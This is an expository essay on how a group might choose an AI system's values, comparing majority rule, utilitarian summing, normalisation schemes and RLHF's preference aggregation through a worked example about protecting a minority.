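# Strength of preference and minority protections when a group chooses an AI system's values

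## How a group might set an AI system's values

An AI system's values are the aims and standards that govern what it does, including which requests it refuses, what it puts effort into, and which aim it favors when two conflict. Today the companies that build these systems set their values, mainly through training. Researchers and some of the companies have begun to ask how a much larger group might set them, whether by voting, giving feedback that developers pool, or negotiating. The members of any large group will disagree, and they will care to very different degrees. A rule that mildly annoys one person may determine whether another can live safely. Some procedures count only which side each person is on, while others also take into account how much each person stands to gain or lose. The choice between these procedures matters most to minorities who need protection from something that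 most people would permit.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers typically make the consequential choices in AI development. They identify a decision on which affected people have preferences at every stage of building a system, from whether to build it at all, through collecting and labelling data, to choosing the training objective. To combine these preferences, they use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group turns conflicting preferences into one decision. They add that some people's preferences may deserve extra weight at a given stage, and that a democratic process should also set those weights.

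### What the group would be choosing

A group can choose an AI system's training target, a set of written rules for it or, in proposals about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), its final goal.

Training targets come largely from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers then fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which answers people favour, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. The method treats disagreement among raters as noise around a shared right answer, but raters may disagree because they hold different values. In that case, Halpern and colleagues point out, fitting one scoring function to all of them amounts to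 making a collective decision without showing how the conflict was resolved.

Written rules are easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the text in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, combines background values with explicit rules. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company modifies individual elements as it learns from use and feedback. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic had shifted from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles but kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

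A clause is one yes-or-no rule in the specification of what an AI system should value or do. A hard constraint is the plainest example. A protection is a clause that shields members of a group from a harm that others would permit or want. Treating a whole specification as a list of clauses leaves out the parts that call for judgement, but it makes it possible to work out exactly who wins and who loses under each procedure.

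The most ambitious candidate for a final goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment, proposed it for a very advanced AI whose builders are already confident that they can give it a complicated goal correctly. Under CEV, the AI would do what people would coherently want if they knew more and had thought further. The Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person's wishes: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better. In the page's example, someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. The friend works out what the person would have asked for had they known this, and brings the lemonade.

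The word "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) restricts the AI to matters on which most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone may want not to be killed by a machine with alien goals. People will probably never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere with that choice. A few people with strong wishes may offset many with weak ones, so agreement is not necessarily a head count. CEV is attractive partly because people who disagree about particular clauses might still accept the procedure while nobody knows what it will produce. Arbital nonetheless advises against CEV as the goal of a first advanced AI, because even a phrase like "know more" is hard to specify and involves value judgements.

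### Votes, pooled feedback and bargains

When a group votes on clauses, each person votes yes or no on each one. Under majority rule, a clause passes if more people vote for it than against it. Other voting rules give each person a stock of votes to spread over several questions, so people can put more votes on the ones they care about.

In pooled feedback, people give their reactions and developers decide how to combine them. RLHF is the standard form, and consultation on written rules is a newer one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method for turning public input into principles for training, and justifies it by the lack of any well-defined process for bringing the public's views into the training of language models. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had collected input from over 1,000 people worldwide and turned it into proposed guidelines for the Model Spec. The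 company then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some changes, deferring others, and setting some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI has also released a dataset, CoVal, that pairs people's rankings of answers with the values behind them, so that researchers can study both whether and why people disagree about a response.

In bargaining, representatives of the parties negotiate several clauses at once and look for a package that all of them will accept. A party can give way on one clause in return for a gain on another. The agreement depends partly on what each party would get if the talks failed.

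### One hundred people and three clauses

Putting numbers on what people want makes these procedures easier to compare. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person, judged by that person's own preferences. Strength of preference is the size of the difference between a person's utilities for two possible group decisions, regardless of which one the person prefers. The sum rule, which philosophers call the utilitarian rule, picks the outcome with the highest total utility. It assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone, which is disputed.

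Suppose 100 people must decide on three clauses. Two larger blocs, M1 and M2, have 36 and 34 members, and a minority, N, has 30. Clause P protects N by making the AI refuse to help anyone identify members of N. This may be a matter of physical safety for N, while everyone else finds the AI slightly less useful. Clause S makes the AI put effort into services that N needs, which leaves slightly less for others. Clause T does not concern N and splits the other 70 people about evenly. The table shows what each person gains or loses if the group adopts a clause rather than rejects it.

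| Clause | Each member of M1 (36 people) | Each member of M2 (34 people) | Each member of N (30 people) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P: the AI refuses to help identify members of N | −4 | −4 | +10 |
| S: the AI gives effort to services N needs | −3 | −3 | +12 |
| T: a question that divides the majority | +12 | −12 | 0 |

If everyone votes as they prefer, N abstains on T, and each person's gains and losses add up across clauses, majority rule and the sum rule give different results on both clauses that N cares about.

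| Clause | Votes for and against | Majority rule | Total gains and total losses | Sum rule |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| P | 30 to 70 | Rejects | 300 against 280 | Adopts |
| S | 30 to 70 | Rejects | 360 against 210 | Adopts |
| T | 36 to 34 | Adopts | 432 against 408 | Adopts |

Clause-by-clause majority voting adopts only T, which leaves the 100 people 24 units better off in total than a specification with none of the three clauses. The sum rule adopts all three, for a total gain of 194. Each member of N moves from 0 to +22, while each member of M1 drops from +12 to +5. M2 fares worst because it loses on all three clauses, and each of its members ends at −19, compared with −12 under majority voting. A rule that weighs strength of preference can therefore help one minority while adding to the losses of another group that is nearly as small.

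S also has a much wider margin than P under the sum rule. S would survive as long as it was worth more than 7 to each member of N. If each member of N valued P at 9 instead of 10, the gains would total 270 against losses of 280, and the sum rule would reject P too. The rule gives N no claim to P itself, so N gets P only while the total gains exceed the total losses.

### The intensity problem

Democratic theorists knew of this conflict long before AI, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its standard treatment in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). According to Casella and Sanchez's *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2017), Dahl held that an intense minority should be able to prevail over an indifferent majority, on ethical and practical grounds, but only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. That condition is hard to meet in practice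 because nobody can observe intensity directly and someone has to decide when the exception applies. Dahl concluded that no such provision was realistically available.

Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of unsigned study notes on the book, reports that Dahl examined two American institutions that supposedly protect intense minorities, judicial review and the equal representation of states in the Senate, and found that neither solves the problem. According to the notes, whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, he thought that a broad consensus on values in the society protects minorities by removing the worst options before anyone votes. If he was right, a well-designed ballot could not save clause P among people who had no such consensus.

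Some people doubt that intensity should count at all. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, open with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and cares enormously that they stay in and talk. Many people's first reaction is that he should have his way, because that is fair and avoids a quarrel. Kendall and Carey distance themselves from the idea that a preference should win just because it is intense. They also complain that Dahl defends his own position only by appealing to stability, without an ethical justification. Dahl had written of majority rule that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

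Kendall and Carey quote the theorist Henry Mayo, who said in 1960 that a bare majority of lukewarm people should overrule a passionate minority of just under half. Mayo thought the case was artificial and likely to arise only where a minority was "alienated or permanent". That qualification is a large concession, because a group that needs an AI system to refuse to identify its members may well be a permanent minority. In the example, N loses by 40 votes on each of the clauses it cares about.

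Mayo's answer has a principle behind it. Majority rule counts every person once and treats both answers equally. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, among rules for choosing between two options based only on which way people vote, majority rule is the only one that does both and also responds in the right direction to every change of mind. A rule that takes account of how strongly people feel has to give up some of this simplicity, and it needs a source for that information.

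### When majority rule comes close to the sum rule

A more practical defence of majority rule is that it usually gives the same result as the sum rule. If everyone who cares about a question cares equally, total gains exceed total losses exactly when more people are in favour than against. For example, everyone with a stake in Clause T has a stake of 12, and both rules adopt it. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) traces the general result to papers by Rae and by Taylor in 1969. They assumed that each voter's utility is either 0 or 1 and is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, simple majority gives the highest expected total utility of all the rules that treat voters alike.

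Pivato's own contribution is to show how unequal strengths of preference can be before the two rules disagree. Majority rule follows the median gain from a clause, and the sum rule follows the mean gain, with losses counted as negative gains. The rules agree exactly when the median and mean have the same sign. The median is −4 and the mean is +0.2 for P, and they are −3 and +1.5 for S, so the rules disagree on both clauses. Pivato also gives a sufficient condition for agreement, which is that the mean is larger in absolute size than the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the gains are spread. The standard deviations are about 6.4 for P and 6.9 for S, so neither clause comes close to meeting this condition.

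He then argues that agreement is usual in large populations. If each person's utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the probability that majority rule picks the option with the highest total approaches 1 as the population grows. The probability is at least 97.5 per cent in an illustration with other distributions, seven options, 10,000 voters and assumed values for the constants in his formula. The theorem is sound, but its assumptions exclude the case that worries minorities. A normal distribution is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal. They differ in the example, where 30 per cent of people gain 10 from P and 70 per cent lose 4, and a population of a million with the same proportions would also vote P down.

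Real ballot propositions give the defence of majority voting some support. In 2016, Casella and Sanchez asked 647 Californians how they would vote on four propositions and had each of them divide 100 points among the four according to importance. They then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each of two groups of respondents. They scored majority voting on a scale where 0 is the expected result of tossing a coin and 100 per cent means that every proposition goes to the side with more points. It scored 94 per cent for one group and 71 per cent for the other, which had rejected a measure on reporting undocumented immigrants by 129 to 125 although its supporters had put more points on it. These are respectable scores for a rule that ignores strength of preference. But because everyone had the same 100 points, the study could not detect whether the ballot as a whole mattered more to one group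 than to others.

Strength of preference can also affect the result through turnout. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) starts with a population in which 51 per cent slightly favour one candidate and 49 per cent strongly favour the other. If everyone has to vote, the 51 per cent win. Suppose instead that voting is voluntary and takes some effort, and that people vote only when the chance of changing the result, multiplied by what the result is worth to them, outweighs that effort. People who care more are then more likely to vote. For P, the members of N have 2.5 times as much at stake as the others. In the simplest version of the model, where votes on both sides are equally likely to change the result, each member of N would be 2.5 times as likely to vote, so N's 30 members would count as 75 against the other 70. A vote for the side that is behind is slightly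 more likely to change the result, which narrows N's lead but does not reverse it. In a large electorate with these proportions, N would win.

The published version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (2015), limits the result to certain conditions on how values, voting costs and the size of the electorate vary. Without those conditions, majority rule can still miss the option with the highest total. The mechanism also works only if people are free not to vote. When a developer recruits a panel and pays its members to answer every question, the 70 people who mildly dislike P all vote, and the protection loses by 40 votes.

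## What strength of preference means and how it can be compared

The sum rule's totals for P, 300 against 280, are meaningful only if a unit is the same size for a member of N as for everyone else. The example relies on two kinds of comparison. One is within a person, such as each member of N caring a little more about S than about P, by 12 to 10. The other is between people, such as P mattering 2.5 times as much to a member of N as to a member of M1. People's own choices can reveal a good deal about comparisons within a person, but economists have argued for most of a century over whether anything can settle comparisons between people.

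The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much a change would help each of them. The sum rule requires only comparisons of changes, while a rule that favours whoever is worst off, such as the philosopher John Rawls's, requires comparisons of how well off people are. Strength of preference concerns changes, so under the sum rule N's claim to P does not depend on whether N is already badly off.

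### What choices between lotteries reveal

A ranking shows the order of someone's preferences but not the size of the gaps between them. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure the gaps from choices between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities of different outcomes. Suppose a member of N has both P and S, and must either give up P for certain or risk losing both. Keeping both is worth 22 to her and keeping S alone is worth 12, so she will accept a risk of up to 10/22, or about 45 per cent. A member of M1 likes a specification with T alone best and one with P and S but not T least, a gap of 19 units. Adding P to his favourite specification would lower its value to him by 4 units, so to keep P out he will accept a risk of up to 4/19, or about 21 per cent, of getting the worst one.

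*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out four conditions, and the method works for anyone whose choices meet them. The person can rank any two lotteries. Her rankings never run in a circle. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both lotteries does not reverse their order. She will always accept a small enough chance of something terrible to get something better. A member of N who would refuse any risk to P, however tiny and whatever the reward, breaks this last condition, and no finite number represents what P is worth to her.

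When the conditions hold, lotteries fix a person's utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit. The zero point doesn't affect the sum rule, which counts only gains and losses, but the size of the unit can change the result. If both of N's numbers are halved, so that P is worth 5 and S is worth 6, each member of N will make exactly the same choices as before, down to the 45 per cent. But the totals for P become 150 against 280, and those for S become 180 against 210, so the sum rule rejects both protections. The lotteries show that P makes up a larger share of what is at stake for N than for M1, but N may still have very little at stake overall.

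### Robbins's objection

Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no evidence could show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't settle it, because A and B may each claim to feel more and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins adds that a blood test wouldn't settle it either, because it would measure blood rather than satisfaction.

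Robbins's most uncomfortable example is a visitor who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an "inferior" one. Robbins thought his readers could mock the visitor or be angry with him, but could not prove him wrong. He was willing to treat everyone as equally capable of satisfaction, but he denied that science had shown that they are. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, similarly doubted that different people's happiness could be added up. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes his remark that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears." According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists still accept Robbins's position.

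Harsanyi thought that Robbins and his followers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing satisfaction between people. Someone who gives a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most is already making such a comparison. In Harsanyi's account, people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same circumstances because they differ in genes, education and experience. If psychological laws connect these traits to satisfaction, then a comparison between two people is an estimate of what the laws imply. The estimate may be badly wrong, but it is still meaningful because it can be true or false.

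Harsanyi still expects people to make significant errors when they judge others from a very different culture or social background. If a group claims to love esoteric abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to find out whether its members enjoy it or deceive themselves. P partly avoids this problem because most people can imagine a threat to physical safety. A clause protecting an unfamiliar religious practice would be harder to judge, as the abstract art is. In both cases, though, mostly outsiders would be estimating what N stands to lose. Harsanyi's reply makes the comparison meaningful but doesn't specify whose estimate a group should use.

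### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi also had a more formal argument for adding utilities, which he published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the four conditions above.
- The group's ranking of lotteries, which expresses what is better overall, meets them too.
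- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for someone. Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle.

It follows that the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people, Ann and Bob, that needs little more than a coin. Measure each person's utility from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let W(a, b) be the group's utility when Ann has a and Bob has b, and set W(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two ways of using the coin. In a joint toss, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails leaves both at 0. In a split toss, heads gives Ann a and leaves Bob at 0, while tails gives Bob b and leaves Ann at 0. Ann has an even chance of a either way, and Bob has an even chance of b, so neither of them minds which toss the group uses. By the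 Pareto principle, the group cannot mind either, which means that

W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

When Bob is at 0 whatever happens, the group's ranking has to follow Ann's, so W(a, 0) is a fixed multiple of a. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and the result is

W(a, b) = (Ann's weight × a) + (Bob's weight × b).

A critic can also reject the argument at the coin toss. Someone who dislikes unequal results may think the joint toss is better, because Ann and Bob then win or lose together. That person has to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries, as some philosophers do, while keeping it for outcomes that are certain.

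The three premises do not determine the weights. Suppose that in the example each unit of N's utility counts w times as much as a unit of anyone else's. P passes if 300w is more than 280, so w must be above 0.93. S passes if 360w is more than 210, so w must be above 0.58. The theorem is therefore compatible with adopting both protections, S alone or neither. A group that accepts the premises but adopts only S is in effect counting each unit of N's utility as between 0.58 and 0.93 of a unit of anyone else's.

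The theorem also allows the weights to change when the individual utilities change. Mongin (1994) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that a proper foundation for utilitarianism would fix the weights independently of those utilities. Without that requirement, a group could learn what N wants and then choose a weight to suit. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) later defended a reading of the theorem that is much closer to classical utilitarianism, but they admit that it does not establish equal weights.

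Equal weights do follow from one further principle, that it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being. But a group can apply this principle only if it can already tell when two people are equally well off. Another of Harsanyi's arguments has the same difficulty. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the group. This observer would favour P, which brings an average gain of 0.2 per person. But to calculate that average, the observer has to compare life as a member of N with life as a member of M1 on a single scale.

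Sen's second objection is that lottery choices reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how much good an outcome does them, so numbers drawn from those choices may not measure well-being alone. If utility were the square root of well-being, a society of two people with well-being of 5 each would score higher than one with a person at 10 and a person at 0, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that the theorem supports utilitarianism only with the added premise that utility rises in proportion to well-being. They also go through other ways to measure well-being, each with its own assumptions. Counting the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice, for example, treats every noticeable step as equally large for everyone, so more sensitive people count for more.

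### Equal range

If nobody can observe the weights, a group can still set everyone's units by convention, using a common rule. This is called scaling, or normalisation. The simplest rule gives each person's worst available option the value 0 and their best the value 1. Weintraub reports in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the philosopher Daniel Hausman considered this the only way to compare preferences, and also unfair. She disputes his argument that it is the only way, and there are other candidates.

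In the example, the best and worst specifications are 22 units apart for each member of N and 19 units apart for everyone else. Equal range therefore divides the numbers for members of N by 22 and everyone else's by 19.

| Clause | Scaled gains | Scaled losses | Sum rule after scaling |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| P | 30 × 10/22 = 13.6 | 70 × 4/19 = 14.7 | Rejects |
| S | 30 × 12/22 = 16.4 | 70 × 3/19 = 11.1 | Adopts |
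| T | 36 × 12/19 = 22.7 | 34 × 12/19 = 21.5 | Adopts |

P fails although nobody's preferences have changed. Dividing by 22 and 19 has the same effect as counting each of N's units as 0.86 of anyone else's, which is below the 0.93 required for P to pass. N loses P partly because it also needs S. If its members had no stake in S, each would put a full unit behind P, and P would pass by 30 to 14.7. Equal range favours people with a single concern over people who need several protections. Giving everyone the same number of vote credits to spread over the clauses also scales preferences in this way.

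The outcome also depends on which questions are on the agenda. If T, in which N has no stake, is removed, the others' range shrinks from 19 to 7, and P fails by 13.6 to 40 and S by 16.4 to 30. If T stays and the group adds a question worth 2 units to each of the 70 and nothing to N, P passes by 13.6 to 13.3. If the group votes on P by itself and scales people's utilities for that question alone, everyone's stake becomes 1, so the sum rule becomes majority rule and P loses by 30 to 70. Whoever draws up the agenda can therefore decide whether P passes by choosing which other questions to include.

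### Equal variance and the person who wants one thing

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a scaling that gives everyone an equal say. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they also intend the method for comparisons between people. To argue against equal range, they use the example of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids all lying. Equal range makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so the ban on lying outweighs saving her family. Equal range therefore gives far too much influence to a theory that sorts every option into two classes.

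Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance instead, which is the square of the standard deviation. Their main argument starts from someone who is indifferent between all the options and so has no influence on the result. The further a person's utilities are from indifference, the more say that person has. In ordinary geometric terms, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so people with equal variance have equal say. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules, including equal range, and they admit that their choice of measure is not obviously correct. A second argument, based on how much each theory can expect to gain from a little extra weight, also leads to equal variance.

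P still fails when everyone's preferences are scaled to have equal variance. If all eight possible specifications count equally, the standard deviation is about 7.8 for a member of N and 6.5 for everyone else. P then fails by 38.4 to 43.1, and S passes by 46.1 to 32.3. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to calculate the variance over all the choices people might face, so that the result doesn't change with each agenda. This also allows one decision to matter more to some people than to others. But someone must then estimate how probable each of those choices is, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that the calculation would often be impractical.

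Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a harder case, in which a powerful AI maximises the sum of everyone's scaled utilities. One man gives the highest possible utility to exactly one option and the lowest possible to all the others. Suppose there are 10,000 options. Because 9,999 of his utilities are the same, their standard deviation is only about one hundredth of the gap between his favourite and the rest. Scaling every person's standard deviation to 1 stretches that gap to about 100. For someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is 2. The man therefore outweighs about 50 such people, even if they all dislike his favourite.

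With n options, his scaled gap is roughly the square root of n. For the eight specifications in the example, it is about 3, so he would count as much as one and a half ordinary voters. An AI choosing how to arrange the world has vastly more options, and with around four billion billion, he would match a billion people. Cederborg notes that two related scalings have the same flaw. With 10,000 options, the man outweighs about 5,000 people if the scaling equalises the average distance from the median option, and about 2,500 if it equalises the average distance between pairs of options.

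The problem would remain even if nobody had such extreme preferences, because someone who likes only 1 per cent of the options still has a scaled gap of about 10, five times that of the person who likes half. The count of 10,000 arguably treats some trivial variations as separate options, but to correct this a group would need an agreed way to decide which differences are trivial. Equal range avoids these large gaps, because it gives the man a gap of 1 like everyone else's, but it still lets Sophie's 1 per cent decide.

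### Money

A more familiar scale is the amount people would pay. Suppose each member of M1 and M2 would pay 10 dollars per unit of utility, or 40 dollars to be rid of P. The members of N are poorer and would pay 8 dollars per unit, or 80 dollars each for P. The total is 2,400 dollars for P and 2,800 against, so P fails even though each member of N would pay twice as much as each opponent. S passes, with 2,880 dollars for it and 2,100 against. If N's members could pay only 5 dollars per unit, S would fail too.

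The obvious correction is to count a poor person's dollar for more, since it usually matters more to them. Robbins objected to this step because it compares two people's satisfactions. His argument is an equally strong objection to the claim that a dollar should count the same for everyone. Nobody can derive that claim from the facts either, and as a convention it favours whichever group is richer. The scale also requires everyone to have some money to offer, so it is a poor fit for protections that mostly matter to people who have none.

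### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a utility monster in 1974, a being that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that the sum rule gives it whatever it wants. A member with far less extreme gains or losses could still defeat P, which passes by only 20 units. If one member of M1 lost 25 from P instead of 4, the losses would total 301 and the gains 300.

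Some utilitarians accept the result. They can argue that if the man really does stand to lose that much, ignoring him would repeat what majority rule does to N. This answer is consistent, but it makes N's safety depend on how one stranger feels. Another response is to dampen extreme preferences for fairness, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention as one purpose that scaling could serve. A cap of 12 units per person on any clause would leave every number in the example unchanged and stop this man from defeating P, but three people like him still could. A cap of 9 would stop more of them, but it would also defeat P.

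It is difficult to choose a cap because the monster and N both benefit from the sum rule's lean towards the strong opinions of minority subgroups. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, call this lean fanaticism and count it as a drawback. They asked online participants to pick the best compromise between three groups of equal size, in cases where one proposal had the highest sum of the groups' benefits and another had the highest product. In one case, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and by 101 dollars for the other two, while another cut it by 51 dollars for everyone. The uneven proposal has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the even one has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201. Participants strongly preferred the proposals with the higher product.

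This is weak evidence against adding utilities, because the participants saw dollars, waiting times and years of life, not utilities. Someone who thinks the second 50 dollars does less good than the first can add up utilities and still choose the even proposal. Multiplying benefits does have one advantage over adding them. When each person's benefit is measured as a gain over a fixed default outcome, as in the Nash bargaining solution, changing the units used for one person's benefit does not change which option wins.

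### Exaggerated reports

All of these rules need information, much of it from people who know how it will affect the decision. If the group takes reported utilities at face value, the 70 opponents of P can defeat it by exaggerating by just over 7 per cent, from 4 to 4.3. N's members could respond by claiming 11, and nothing would stop both sides from raising their numbers further, which would leave the people who answered honestly worst off.

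Under equal range, people gain nothing by multiplying all their numbers by the same factor, because the scaling cancels the increase. They can still misreport how their stakes divide between clauses. Opponents of P who report honestly put 21 per cent of their total against it. If all 70 opponents claimed 43 per cent, they would outweigh N even if every member of N put their whole total on P.

A group can rely on evidence that is harder to fake. It can look at what happens to people in N's position when others identify them, which fits Harsanyi's view that a comparison between people is an estimate about their psychology. It can also require people to give up something else to back a strong claim. Lloyd Shapley argued in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967) that negotiation already does this, since bargainers have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they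 want. But what people will give up also depends on what they have and on what happens to them if they refuse. A member of N who would be in danger without P may give up S to get it, while an opponent who would be content with either result need not give up anything.

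## What training feedback and public consultations do with strong minority views

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers rather than vote on clause P directly. A rater might see a request to find out which people in a town belong to N, along with two answers, one that refuses and one that helps. The rater then picks the better one. When raters disagree, the method developers use to combine their choices works as a voting rule.

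### One score for every answer

Each comparison records which answer the rater picked and nothing about how much the rater cared. To turn the comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of picking an answer depends on its lead in score. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

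Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. When they train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The formula describes one person whose choices are slightly erratic. If 30 raters choose the refusal and 70 choose the helpful answer, the fitted scores describe one imaginary rater who picks the refusal 30 per cent of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this rater a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

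Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove this briefly by showing that when the scores fit the data best, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so answers that win more often on average have higher scores.

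The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so the score for one answer affects the scores for others. Halpern and colleagues report that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule, and the refusal loses by 30 to 70. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which an assistant for college applicants has users mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. The majority avoids a small inconvenience, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

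### Ranks as a substitute for strength

With three or more options, the Borda count can reject the option that a majority ranks first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. An option earns 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five voters put blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

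Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this as a defect because they think a model should return what the majority prefers. The result is more attractive for a minority. The two voters who put blue last have a larger effect than the three who put red second, because Borda counts how many options a person places between two others, which is a crude measure of how strongly they prefer one to the other.

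The same thing happens in the running example if people compare whole specifications and always choose the one they prefer. There are eight specifications, so each person gives 7 points to their favourite and 0 to their least favourite. If a person likes some specifications equally, those specifications share their points.

| Clauses adopted | Points from each member of M1 | Points from each member of M2 | Points from each member of N | Total |
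|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 361 |
| P | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 281 |
| S | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 411 |
| T | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 369 |
| P and S | 0 | 4 | 6.5 | 331 |
| P and T | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 289 |
| S and T | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 419 |
| P, S and T | 4 | 0 | 6.5 | 339 |

The winning specification includes S and T but not P. Adding S to a specification moves it up four places in the ranking of each member of N and down one place in everyone else's, a gain of 120 points against a loss of 70. Adding P moves it up only two places for each member of N and down two for everyone else, a gain of 60 points against a loss of 140. N's members value the two clauses almost equally, at 10 and 12, but S moves a specification up twice as many places in their rankings because ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between specifications.

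Whether N succeeds with S also depends on which other specifications are compared. If T is left out, only four remain. Choosing S then gains each member of N two places and loses everyone else one, so S fails by 70 to 60. In RLHF, the agenda is the pool of answers, which the model itself usually generates. Halpern and colleagues point out that models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that adding copies can change the other answers' scores even if nobody's preferences change.

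Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If M2's 34 members rank "S and T" last instead of sixth, that option's total falls from 419 to 351, and S alone wins with 411. Each member of M2 then loses 3 instead of 15, but M1 is worse off.

Before fitting the scores, many developers also take a majority vote among the raters for each pair of answers and keep only the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A contest won by 51 to 49 then counts as much as one won by 99 to 1. In the running example, "S and T" wins five of its seven contests, more than any other specification, so the outcome is the same. But if raters only compare a refusal with a helpful answer, P still loses.

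### Noisy choices carry some strength

The examples so far assume that everyone always chooses the option they prefer. Real raters are less consistent, and how inconsistent they are can indicate how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person's choices follow the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, with the person's own utilities in place of the scores. A member of N, who gains 10 from P, picks it 99.995 per cent of the time. An opponent, who loses 4, picks it 1.8 per cent of the time. Across the 100 people, P wins 31 per cent of comparisons, so training rejects it.

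Dividing everyone's utilities by ten makes the choices noisier. A member of N then picks P 73 per cent of the time, and an opponent picks it 40 per cent of the time. In 100 comparisons, one for each person, N's members add 6.93 wins to an even split and the opponents take away 6.91. P therefore wins 50.02 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher than the alternative. If the utilities were divided by nine instead, P would win 49.92 per cent and the reward model would score it lower.

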